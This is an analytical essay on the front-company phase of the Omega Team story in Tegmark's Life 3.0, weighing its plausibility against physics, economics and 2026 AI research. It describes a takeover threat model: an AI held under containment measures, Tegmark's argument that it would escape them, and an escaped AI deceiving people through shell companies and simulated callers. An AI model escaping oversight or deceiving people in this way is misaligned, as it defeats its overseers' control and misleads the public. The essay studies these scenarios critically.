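# The Front-Company Phase of the Omega Team Story in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

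## What happens in the front-company phase

*Life 3.0* is a book for general readers about the future of artificial intelligence. Its author, Max Tegmark, teaches physics at MIT and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Before the first chapter, Tegmark (2017) tells a short story, "The Tale of the Omega Team", in which the Omegas, a secret group inside an AI company, build a machine named Prometheus that becomes far more intelligent than any person. They use it to take over the world. About a month after the book was published, the magazine Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), crediting Knopf, the book's American publisher. The magazine made a few small cuts, including a passage on hacking companies for stock tips, but kept the pages on the front-company phase.

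The front-company phase comes in the middle of the story, mostly under the heading "New Technologies", after the Omegas have made a fortune in entertainment and before they go into politics. Prometheus designs inventions, and the Omegas sell them through firms they own that have no visible connection to one another. Tegmark doesn't use the name "front-company phase" himself. A front company does real business while hiding who controls it, whereas a shell company has little or no business of its own and exists to hold assets or hide an owner. In the story, Tegmark writes of shell companies, proxies and "a series of intermediaries", and he uses "shell" loosely, since some of his shells recruit staff. He uses the phrase "front organizations" only in chapter 4, where he retells the plot with Prometheus out of the Omegas' control.

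### The first three months

The story starts at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus is slightly worse than the Omegas at programming AI systems but vastly faster, so they have it redesign itself, and each version builds a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Version 5.0 is running by two in the afternoon. By nightfall the Omegas have put version 10.0 to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks such as transcribing audio. Every dollar they spend on rented computing earns more than two, and they double their money every eight hours until they are making about $1 million a day, the most they can earn without drawing attention. On Sunday night they watch the first animated film Prometheus has made. The next Friday they open a streaming site, which takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months.

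Through the media company, the Omegas fund what follows and learn to hide a business of any size. Their cover story is that the company buys its shows from independent producers, typically start-ups in poor regions. These producers are fake. The Omegas place them in cities such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, which few journalists are likely to visit, and the handful of real employees there tell visitors that the production team works somewhere else. When people begin to suspect that the company has a powerful AI, it hires spokespeople in Manhattan and real screenwriters around the world, none of whom know about Prometheus. The subcontracting is so tangled that most employees assume someone in another office is doing the work. The Omegas also build large data centres under seemingly unaffiliated shell companies, so that their cloud-computing bills won't attract suspicion. The people running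 these data centres think they manage an ordinary commercial cloud service.

### Why the inventions come late

The Omegas considered selling inventions from the beginning, along with games, films, books and investing in the stock market. They compared the options by rate of return, which counted against inventions because manufacturing is slow. They also wanted their first products to be valuable, purely digital and easy for a human to understand, the last because they feared Prometheus would escape.

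Computer games promised the Omegas the highest returns. They estimated that $1 million of computing could produce a game that earned $250 million in a week, and that a suite of such games would soon bring in $10 billion. A security specialist on the team persuaded them not to make games. The Omegas could not be sure how Prometheus's goals would change as it rewrote itself, so they kept the main system off the internet and let it send messages and documents only to a single computer they controlled. A game, like any complicated program Prometheus wrote, could give it a way out, because they could not fully understand what the program would do on a connected machine.

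The Omegas' workaround for the online chores was a stripped-down simulated computer they called Pandora's Box. For transcription, one audio file went in and one text file came out, and then the Omegas wiped the box's memory and reinstalled the program. Games couldn't run this way because they need full use of the player's hardware, and a curious player might take a game apart and find the box. So the Omegas gave up games, along with the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They thought films carried no such risk.

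Because of the same fear, the Omegas refuse to build robotic construction facilities under Prometheus's direct control, even though these would be the quick way to use the improvements it has found to its own hardware. Instead, Prometheus can describe a device or manufacturing technique in writing, and people can read the description, test it and build the device themselves. Prometheus can then affect the physical world only through human judgement and labour, but the programme can go no faster than people can learn.

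### From research reports to a technology boom

Within its first week, Prometheus gives the Omegas a step-by-step plan for growing their business, and it keeps revising the plan as its data and computing power increase. The Omegas use Prometheus as an oracle that answers their questions. Over the following months, their businesses establish themselves in one part of the economy after another.

The Omegas hire many first-rate scientists and engineers for the laboratory work and spread them over several sites. They send each site internal research reports on new physical effects and manufacturing methods. Prometheus writes these reports, but the Omegas present them as the work of colleagues at the other sites. This is believable because scientists in a large company expect to read results from people they have never met.

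Tegmark explains this speed by comparing it to teaching. Ordinary research and development takes years, largely because of slow trial and error, but a good teacher can take students through a science much faster than they could have discovered it on their own. Prometheus already knows the next steps, so progress is limited only by how quickly people can understand and build the right things. It is unclear whether a real AI could know these steps without running the experiments. Prometheus can also predict how long people will need to master a given device with given tools, and it uses those predictions to choose the order of work, starting with tools that people can understand and build quickly and that help in making more advanced tools. The engineers use their own machines to build better machines, which saves money and leaves the Omegas less exposed to outside threats.

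Within two years this produces computer hardware much better than anything the world has seen. The Omegas don't sell it because they don't want to help competitors, so they use it only to upgrade Prometheus.

What the public sees is a run of unknown companies with astonishing products.

| Where | Product | Stage in the story |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass and charges in under a minute | Launched |
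| Finland | A cheap solar panel with twice the efficiency of the best competitors | Released |
| Germany | Mass-producible wire that superconducts (carries current without resistance) at room temperature | Announced |
| Boston | A weight-loss drug that, its makers say, works and has no side effects | Phase II trial; rumours of a similar drug on the black market in India |
| California | A cancer drug that makes the immune system attack cells with any of the most common cancerous mutations | Phase II trial |
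| All over the world | Robots, none of them close to human intelligence | In use and spreading |

The battery quadruples the energy stored per kilogram. The two drugs are less far along than the other products, since a Phase II trial tests whether a treatment works in patients and larger trials normally follow. Tegmark does not give exact dates for any of these products, but the energy inventions must arrive fairly early, because about two years after launch or soon after, the Omegas' news channels are already praising breakthroughs that have sharply cut the cost of renewable power. The robots take the longest to have their effect, replacing most workers in manufacturing, transport, warehousing, retail, construction, mining, farming, forestry and fishing over the following years.

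### Lawyers, jobs and donations

A skilled team of lawyers keeps anyone from noticing that all these firms have the same owner. The Omegas control them through chains of intermediaries, while Prometheus floods the world's patent offices with applications in the names of proxies. The patents gradually let the Omegas dominate every area of technology. Most of the new companies also stay off the stock market. Their stated reason is that shareholders who cared only about profit would block their spending on good works.

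The companies are exceptionally profitable, and they spend a significant share of their profits on hiring people for local projects, under slogans such as "Investing in our community". Often these are the same people who lost their jobs when the new firms ruined their employers. Prometheus works out which jobs in each place would most benefit the workers and the neighbourhood at the least cost. Where the government already provides a good deal, the money tends to go to culture, caregiving and community building. In poorer regions it also pays for schools, healthcare, day care, elder care, affordable housing, parks and basic infrastructure. Local people mostly agree that someone should have done all this long ago. The companies also donate generously to local politicians and make sure they look good for encouraging the work.

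The technology boom makes the Omegas powerful enemies, starting with every firm it undercuts, and they use these projects to make sure they have more friends than enemies. Tegmark calculates that they can afford to do this. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income, so doubling their incomes would cost about 4% of world income, which is within reach for a business empire that is absorbing ever more of the economy.

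The political takeover grows out of these alliances. Within a year of the first launch, the Omegas add free news channels to their media business. At about two years, having won viewers' trust, they begin using the channels to persuade. Their programme includes tax cuts, free trade, open borders and "socially responsible companies", and most of it weakens governments. Established industries get in one another's way by all asking for bailouts at once. Parties that back the programme win landslides in country after country, with candidates Prometheus has picked. A group of companies also sets up a Humanitarian Alliance, supposedly to coordinate the community projects. Its budget outgrows those of all governments combined, and it effectively becomes a world government. Tegmark doesn't say when the process ends, but in chapter 4 he says it took the Omegas "many years".

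### What Tegmark says the story is for

Tegmark does not offer this as a forecast. In a footnote, he says he assumed the economy and technology of 2017 for simplicity, even though most researchers at the time guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away. He adds that the plan should get easier as more services can be ordered online with no questions asked.

Tegmark returns to the story in chapter 4, where he breaks an AI takeover into three steps: build an AI as capable as a human, use it to create a superintelligence, then use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world. He thinks none of the three is easy to dismiss, but he finds the general arguments "frustratingly vague", so he turns to detailed scenarios. He writes that readers should take these "with a grain of salt", since they mainly show how little anyone knows about what will happen. The Omega story is at the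 fastest and most dramatic end of the range. Tegmark studies it because people who cannot convince themselves that such an extreme case is very unlikely need to understand it well enough to take precautions in time. In an interview about the whole book for the Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017) podcast, he calls it boring to quibble over whether to worry, and wants to know what people can do today to improve the odds.

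This modest standard seems a fair one for the story. A scenario can be worth preparing for without being probable, but it has to be coherent, and one objection is that this one isn't. *How AI could run the world*, an October 2018 web article from Mind Matters, argues that Tegmark never tries to explain why Prometheus wants anything, and that being a powerful computing tool is no reason to have a plan. On this view, the story relies on magic where it should explain Prometheus's motives.

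The complaint mostly doesn't apply to the front-company phase, because people choose the aims there. Before they switched Prometheus on, the Omegas already meant to take over the world and had set up shell companies, opened thousands of false accounts for the online chores and written the press releases for their media business. Prometheus's growth plan serves their purpose, and a system can work out how best to achieve someone else's goal without wanting it. Tegmark also states in chapter 4 that the Omegas programmed Prometheus to pursue certain goals. Mind Matters quotes the story from the magazine excerpt, which does not include that chapter.

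Prometheus's continued obedience in this phase is harder to explain. The plot requires it, and in the story Prometheus answers "dutifully" for years. Yet Tegmark argues that a machine in its position would probably try to break out, whatever its goal, because it could reach almost any goal faster without slow and nervous humans in charge. He also thinks it would very likely succeed. One weakness he points to is that Prometheus produces far too many documents for the Omegas and their employees to check for tricks, and the front-company phase depends on such documents.

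Tegmark then sketches what Prometheus would do if it escaped. It follows much the same business plan, but without the Omegas' restrictions. It sells the computer games they were afraid to sell and secretly builds the robot factories they refused to build, in uranium mines. It writes nearly all its own legal papers and hires human spokespeople for its companies, who don't realise that almost everyone they meet on video calls is a simulation.

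## Whether AI-written research could produce a technology boom

The Omegas won't let Prometheus run a factory, so every invention in the front-company phase starts as a document that a person has to read. Tegmark thinks development could still be fast, because the documents would give engineers the next steps and let them skip most of the usual trial and error.

The engineers do test what they read, but much as students repeat a classic experiment, to see for themselves that it works. Tegmark calls Prometheus "far from omniscient", yet he never shows one of its reports being wrong. Suppose a new product needs twenty new steps, each building on the last. If Prometheus is right about each step 90% of the time, the chance that all twenty work the first time is about 12%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. If it were much less accurate than that, the engineers would have to return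 to trial and error.

Tegmark has to assume that existing data are enough to predict new physics and chemistry, and that a few experiments will confirm the predictions. He also has to assume that engineers can build from written reports alone, with no one to show them how. Either assumption could fail even if the other holds. Prometheus might write clear instructions for a material that cannot exist, or it might identify the right material but fail to explain in writing how to make it.

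### Learning physics from text

In the version that Nautilus reprinted, Prometheus learns from a local copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter, some of YouTube and much of Facebook. Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review in 2018, doubted that this would be enough. Tegmark argues that any universal computer can run the same computation as any other, and concludes that intelligence needs an internet connection but no body. Impett replied that the first claim is irrelevant to the second. He wrote that AI researchers all accept Turing's proof about universal computers, but that many would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter "rather than by touching and interfering with it".

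This is a bigger problem for the inventions than for the Omegas' films. A film only has to please people, and the web is full of evidence about what people like. Whether a compound superconducts depends on how its electrons behave, and the answer may not be in any document. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from AI, gives particle physics as an example in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Physicists already have plenty of clever theories, he writes, but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

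On the other hand, old data can contain discoveries that everyone has missed. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use to edit genes. A machine that had read everything might well have found this use earlier. But CRISPR already existed in nature and biologists had described it, whereas nobody has yet made or described a room-temperature superconducting wire.

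Even finding recorded facts can be hard. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool. A superintelligence could presumably write such a tool, so retrieval is a much smaller obstacle than data that nobody has collected.

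Impett's objection is also somewhat weaker because Prometheus can interact with the physical world through the engineers who test its reports. Tegmark says its data keep growing, so the engineers' results could be fed back to it. But Prometheus would then learn only as fast as a human laboratory works, and the story depends on it avoiding most of that wait.

### The inventions as engineering problems

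The South Korean battery has to store four times as much energy per kilogram as an ordinary one. Good lithium-ion cells today store roughly 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram, so the new one would need to store 1,000 or more. The best specialist cells reach about half that. The target is still chemically possible in principle, since the theoretical limit for lithium-sulphur cells, for example, is above 2,000.

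The charging time is harder to believe, and no laptop battery in 2026 comes close to it. If an ordinary laptop battery holds 60 watt-hours, the new one holds 120, and filling it in one minute takes 7.2 kilowatts. A home charger supplies about that much to an electric car, and it is about 70 times the output of a 100-watt laptop charger. The battery would weigh only about 120 grams. If it had roughly the heat capacity of today's cells, it would warm by 36°C for every 1% of the energy it wasted as heat. At 5% it would warm by 180°C, and a lithium-ion cell can catch fire at that temperature. So the inventors would need a cell that wasted almost no energy, as well as a new charger and a thick cable.

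Today's best solar panels turn about a quarter of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, so the Finnish panel would have to convert around half. A single-junction cell, which absorbs light in one material, can convert at most about 33% of ordinary sunlight, because low-energy light passes straight through it and high-energy light loses its surplus energy as heat. The Finnish firm would have to stack several materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum, or find another way around the limit. Laboratory cells with several layers have reached about 40% in ordinary sunlight, but they are very expensive. Tegmark's panel is also cheap, which may be harder to achieve than the efficiency.

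The German wire depends most on predicting something new. No known law of physics forbids a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but nobody has confirmed one. All known materials that superconduct at ordinary pressure must be cooled to more than 100°C below zero. Chemists can't work out from theory which compound to try, so they have to search. If they found one, manufacturers would still have to learn to make wire from it. After physicists discovered a family of ceramic superconductors in 1986, manufacturers needed about twenty years to learn how to turn them into long lengths of usable tape.

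Tegmark is more careful with the two drugs. Both are still in Phase II trials, so he allows time for clinical testing, and Prometheus's intelligence doesn't make patients respond sooner. The weight-loss drug is the invention that people have come closest to making without a superintelligence. Researchers published a year-long Phase II trial of semaglutide for weight loss in 2018, and American regulators approved the drug for that use in 2021. It works, but it often causes nausea and other side effects, which Tegmark's drug supposedly doesn't. The cancer drug has no real equivalent. The closest treatments are vaccines that companies make separately for each patient's tumour, some of which have reached Phase III.

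Robots already do a lot of factory and warehouse work, mostly in places arranged to suit them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, compared general-purpose robots' dexterity to an extremely drunk person's, but said they were improving rapidly.

### Whether more thinking can make up for slow experiments

The same Forethought paper makes one of the strongest recent cases for a boom on something like Tegmark's scale. It defines AI research effort as the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. On trends up to early 2025, that effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing about 4% a year. Total research effort should therefore grow far faster than it ever has once AI contributes as much as all human researchers.

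Progress would speed up by less than research effort grows, because each field gets harder as researchers use up its easier discoveries, and many people working at once get in one another's way. The paper estimates that a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up, would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort. Its conservative scenario has AI effort growing fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth in that scenario. It concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

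The allowance for experiments is the weak part of this calculation. It assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments at some rate, which is only sometimes true. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each experiment, and then study the results in minute detail. They could also use simulations in fields such as materials science, or have AI managers direct people to run many experiments in parallel. But they would still have to wait for the result of a test that takes three months. According to the paper, drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics, but progress is an average, so mathematics, computing and simulation could supply most of the century of progress. That doesn't help the Omegas much, because their boom consists of batteries, solar panels, wire, drugs and robots.

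A tenfold speed-up would give the Omegas twenty years of ordinary progress in two years, but even that would not quite be enough. Lithium-ion cells have only roughly tripled their energy per kilogram since they went on sale in 1991, so twenty years at that pace would not produce the battery Tegmark describes.

Amodei addresses the same question by asking how much extra intelligence helps when something else limits progress. Biological processes in cells and animals take a fixed amount of time, and he says the same limit applies to hardware and materials science. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the researchers are. He adds that some systems are too chaotic to predict and that laws and habits also slow progress, though clever researchers can find ways around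 some of these obstacles over time.

Still, Amodei thinks more talent could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. He estimates that about one such discovery a year drives over half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries are new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as better microscopes, genome sequencing and CRISPR. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill is scarcer than laboratory time. This is good support for Prometheus's policy of putting tools first.

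But Amodei also relies on most of these discoveries being independent, so that many teams can work on them at once. The Omegas' engineers use each new machine to build a better one, so they can't begin the next until the last one works. If each round of learning, building and testing takes four months, they can complete only six rounds in two years. Chips are especially slow to make. An advanced chip normally spends about three months in the factory, so if the engineers learn from each chip before making the next, they could make at most about eight in two years, even with no time spent on designing them or building the factory. Better computer hardware within two years may be the least plausible part of the story's timeline.

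Amodei compares the AI he describes to a senior scientist telling graduate students which experiments to run. Prometheus directs its engineers in a similar way, but Amodei's AI depends on the results of the experiments. His version seems more believable, and progress would still be very fast by present standards.

### Laboratory results in 2026

AI has moved fastest in fields where a computer can check the work. A proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can run code against tests, often within minutes. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that most recent AI discoveries have come where checking is quick, as in mathematics, where AI agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's old problems a month. Prometheus's first weekend of rewriting its own software was also work that could be checked quickly. A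 battery design takes longer to check because somebody has to build the battery. Tegmark also admits that the Omegas could not screen everything Prometheus wrote, so they would have to take much of it on trust.

Protein design is a useful test because a laboratory can check the results. Anthropic asked two versions of its AI model Claude to design small proteins that would stick to particular target proteins, the way many medicines work. It gave them a long prompt, research papers, existing protein-design software and up to 48 hours for each session, but no further scientific help. Two outside firms made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 stuck to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. The best set-up had a success rate of 35%, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.

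These results are excellent, but they are far from the accuracy that the front-company phase needs. Most of the designs failed, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to work. On TNFα, a target for some important anti-inflammatory drugs, the less capable model succeeded and the more capable one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A low success rate is tolerable with proteins because a laboratory can make dozens at once and keep the best. A sequence of letters also specifies exactly which protein to make, so working from a written description is about as easy here as it will ever be. There is no such code for a new battery or superconducting wire.

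The laboratory tests still take weeks, and a protein that binds to its target is only a first step towards a drug. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported Anthropic's claim that its Mythos 5 model sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. But the company also says that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

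Tegmark's argument is stronger for research delays that have little to do with how long natural processes take. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two routine chemical measurements, with a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and they matched the laboratory's. The laboratory's finished report had taken four days, even though such measurements take only minutes and its staff spent about two minutes processing each spectrum of one type. Most of the four days must have been spent waiting for someone to do the work, and a machine can remove that kind of wait.

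The best-known case of 2026 is also the most disputed. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They picked 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Prometheus would be good at this sort of search through old data. But the agents could not tell from the databases what the enzymes do, and in early October nobody knew. Anthropic had already built its own laboratory to test Claude's ideas.

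It isn't clear how much of the discovery was Claude's. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. He called the result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence that an AI can choose the next step by itself.

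Tests of AI systems often leave out the choice of research direction. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, the best systems of early 2025 matched experts' scores when the time limit was about four hours or less. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the tasks are self-contained and well defined, with quick feedback. Machine-learning researchers also have to choose between directions and coordinate with other teams, and they often wait days for an experiment to finish. Prometheus has to choose the direction for every engineer the Omegas employ, and a wrong choice could waste months of their work.

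Real laboratories are also starting to do without the people Tegmark's mechanism depends on. Adaptyv, one of the firms that tested Claude's proteins, has automated much of its bench work, and AI agents can send it designs directly over the internet. The Omegas refused to give Prometheus this kind of access. Such access saves time because no engineer has to understand a design before a machine makes it, but it also removes the human check the Omegas relied on.

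## Whether one owner could outcompete every other firm

Even if Prometheus could invent as fast as Tegmark imagines, it might not make the Omegas very rich, because other companies might have an AI just as good. Tegmark accepts this in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, where he writes that the Omegas' ways of making quick money were so profitable only because they "held a monopoly on their technology". On Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, if several companies had owned software that could do the online chores, they would have undercut one another until the chores paid almost nothing. He adds that it is hard to double your money even once a year when competitors sell something similar for next to nothing.

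### Why a fast takeoff would give a monopoly

Tegmark's case for the monopoly depends on how fast AI improves, an idea he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. In a fast takeoff, an AI goes from below human ability to far above it in days. Its owner could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world, before anyone could copy the technology. If the same progress took decades of small steps, other companies would catch up.

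Bostrom relates the speed of a takeoff to how much skilled effort goes into improving the AI, which he calls optimisation power, and how hard the AI is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

At first, people do the work of improving the AI. Once the AI does most of that work itself, the effort going into it grows with the AI's ability. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI further, stays about the same, the AI's ability then doubles at regular intervals. Recalcitrance could also rise as the easy improvements run out, which would slow or stop the doubling. Tegmark leaves both possibilities open.

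Prometheus can double its ability within hours because it needs only new software, whereas new chips would have taken months or years. The Omegas had made up for their poor early programs with a vast amount of hardware, which created a hardware overhang, meaning that better software could suddenly put the same machines to much greater use. Tegmark also describes a "content overhang", since the first version of Prometheus wasn't capable enough to use most of the web data it already had. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that expands chip production. The Omegas' first weekend involves only software. Their secret chips arrive up to two years later, when the Omegas are already far ahead.

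A monopoly would also depend on how quickly the AI became cheap to run. Tegmark imagines a first human-level AI that costs $1 million for every hour of human-level work. It would make headlines, but its makers would go on paying human programmers to improve it, because they are much cheaper. Letting the AI take over would make sense only once its cost had fallen well below a programmer's wage, perhaps to $1 an hour. If the cost fell gradually and in public, a monopoly would be harder to establish, because other companies would have plenty of warning and probably expensive AIs of their own. The Omegas skip that stage because Prometheus overtakes them within hours.

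A fast takeoff also explains only how the monopoly begins, but the front-company phase requires it to last for years. If one small team can get from a mediocre program to a superintelligence in a weekend, a second team that finds the method a year later can do the same. The Omegas would still be ahead if Prometheus had kept improving in the meantime, but if it had reached a limit, the newcomers could nearly catch up within days. No rival project ever appears in the story, and Tegmark doesn't explain why.

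### How far the early money goes

After three months the Omegas' media company takes in over $100 million a day, or about $36.5 billion a year. The Omegas still have to pay for advertising, staff and data centres out of that revenue, although the films cost almost nothing to make.

That is a lot for a new company but not for a research budget. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in its annual filing for 2025 that it had spent more than $200 billion on research and development (R&D) over five years, an average of more than $40 billion a year. The World Intellectual Property Organization expects the world to spend $3.4 trillion on R&D in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026). Companies alone spent a record $1.5 trillion in 2025.

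So if the Omegas spent all their revenue on research, they would account for about 1% of the world's research spending and 2.4% of what companies spend. Tegmark assumed the economy of 2017, when budgets were smaller, but even if the world total were half as large, the Omegas' share would be only about 2%. No country comes close to a majority either. In *End of Year Edition*, Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues (2025) estimated that China and the United States each accounted for about 27% of the world's research spending in 2024.

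Tegmark nevertheless has the Omegas reach "domination in all areas of technology". They can't do this by outspending everyone, so their research has to produce far more per dollar than anyone else's, and the profits from each product have to pay for the next. To get from $36.5 billion a year to the $1.5 trillion that all companies spend, they would need to grow about 41-fold, or a little over five doublings. That would take less than two years if they doubled every four months, and more than five years if they doubled once a year. Batteries and solar panels need factories, and their development has to wait for experiments, so the slower rate seems more likely. It would still fit Tegmark's claim in chapter 4 that people who controlled such an AI might take over the world "in a matter of years". But a rival with a comparable AI could force prices down at any point in those years and cut off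 the profits the Omegas were reinvesting.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that any team would get such a lead in the first place. In his review of the book, *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017), he accepts that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow and kept it secret for long enough. He replies that this tells us very little about how likely a team is to find one. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden improvement of itself.)

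In Hanson's reading, the story depends on a simple, general method that nobody has discovered yet. The method must make a computer better at thinking in general before the computer is good at most particular tasks, and then let it learn any skill from modest amounts of data and hardware. One small team must find this method while no other team is remotely close. Hanson sees little in the history of technology to suggest this, since technology has mostly advanced gradually and leading teams have usually had modest leads. The closest precedent he can think of is when humans first learned to talk, reason and copy one another's behaviour, but those abilities didn't appear suddenly, and humans took roughly a million years to take over the planet.

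He also compares Prometheus with a student. If people learned as Prometheus does, they would spend their early years becoming clever in general, without learning much about anything, and then apply that ability to particular subjects. Real students mostly learn specific skills and are famously bad at transferring them. A month after a lecture, they struggle with an exam question that differs only slightly from what they heard. Tegmark's AI would therefore have to generalise much better than people do. This is possible, since a machine need not share students' weaknesses, but Tegmark has to assume it.

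Hanson says he is "underwhelmed" by Tegmark's other arguments. Tegmark suspects that a thinking machine could have a simpler design than the human brain. He observes that people have coordinated over ever larger distances through history, and he doubts that a balance of power between several superintelligent AIs would last. Hanson doesn't think a slow trend towards coordination is much reason to expect one AI to take over quickly.

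He wrongly writes that Prometheus manages without vast amounts of hardware. Tegmark says in chapter 4 that the Omegas had it. This correction makes the fast takeoff easier to believe, but it makes the monopoly harder to believe, because the biggest technology companies also have vast amounts of hardware.

Tegmark can reply that the story isn't a forecast. He writes that respected researchers disagree about both the fast takeoff and the single winner, and concludes that "we simply don't know yet". For every scenario in the chapter, he knows at least one respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility. But that doesn't make a single winner likely, and Hanson's point about modest leads gives some reason to expect several.

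Events since 2017 have partly supported both Tegmark and Hanson. A large language model trained mainly on general text can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, which makes it much closer to Tegmark's general learner than to a collection of separate skills. In Hanson's favour, though, these models needed enormous amounts of data and hardware, and they improved over years. The method was not secret either, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, the year *Life 3.0* came out.

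### Competition between AI developers in 2026

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which company leads depends partly on the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models roughly tied on the group's index of benchmarks. When Epoch AI's staff graded the two models on tasks from their own work, Anthropic's scored 17 points higher. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

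AI prices have fallen much as Tegmark says they would in a competitive market. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, processing a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, cost $20. By early 2025 a faster and better model cost about four cents, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Much of this 500-fold drop came from greater efficiency, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings as profit.

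Rivals also learn from one another quickly, and they can copy what the leader had to discover for itself. Tom Davidson gives two examples in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time alone made similar systems much easier to build.

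None of this proves that the gap will stay small. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so a comparison of public models could miss a larger lead. AI is also doing more of the research that produces the next AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

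A delay of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. At that rate, the models of a developer six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long as the leader's models can. That is a serious disadvantage when competing for a programming contract, but it is far smaller than the Omegas' lead.

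### Whether a small lead could grow

Davidson explains when a small lead would become a large one. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio for ever. He thinks advanced AI could make growth itself speed up, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers, who would produce more output. He models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

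where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose that one firm starts at 2, another starts at 1, and k is 0.1 a year. After four years the first firm has reached 10 and the second about 1.7. After 4.9 years the first has reached 100 and the second about 2. The equation gives infinite output for the first firm at year five, so it can describe only a limited period, but within that period a two-to-one lead has become a fifty-to-one lead.

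How far such growth could go for AI itself depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by Forethought, concludes that accelerating growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the rounds. Prometheus goes through four redesigns in its first five hours. Today's developers release major new models every few months, which gives competitors time to study one before the next arrives.

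Davidson's main objection to his own argument is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. He thinks a leading country could outgrow everyone else only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replied that leaks and spying would largely stop once AIs did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country might then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The Omegas are less well protected because they employ many human engineers, but those engineers know only about the inventions. A competitor who takes apart the South Korean battery may learn how to make it but won't learn how to build Prometheus, and the Omegas can bring out a better battery.

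In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might extend by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Before the monopoly ended, it would then need to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital. Davidson values the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted nine months, a company that started with $1 trillion of capital would have to double it every month.

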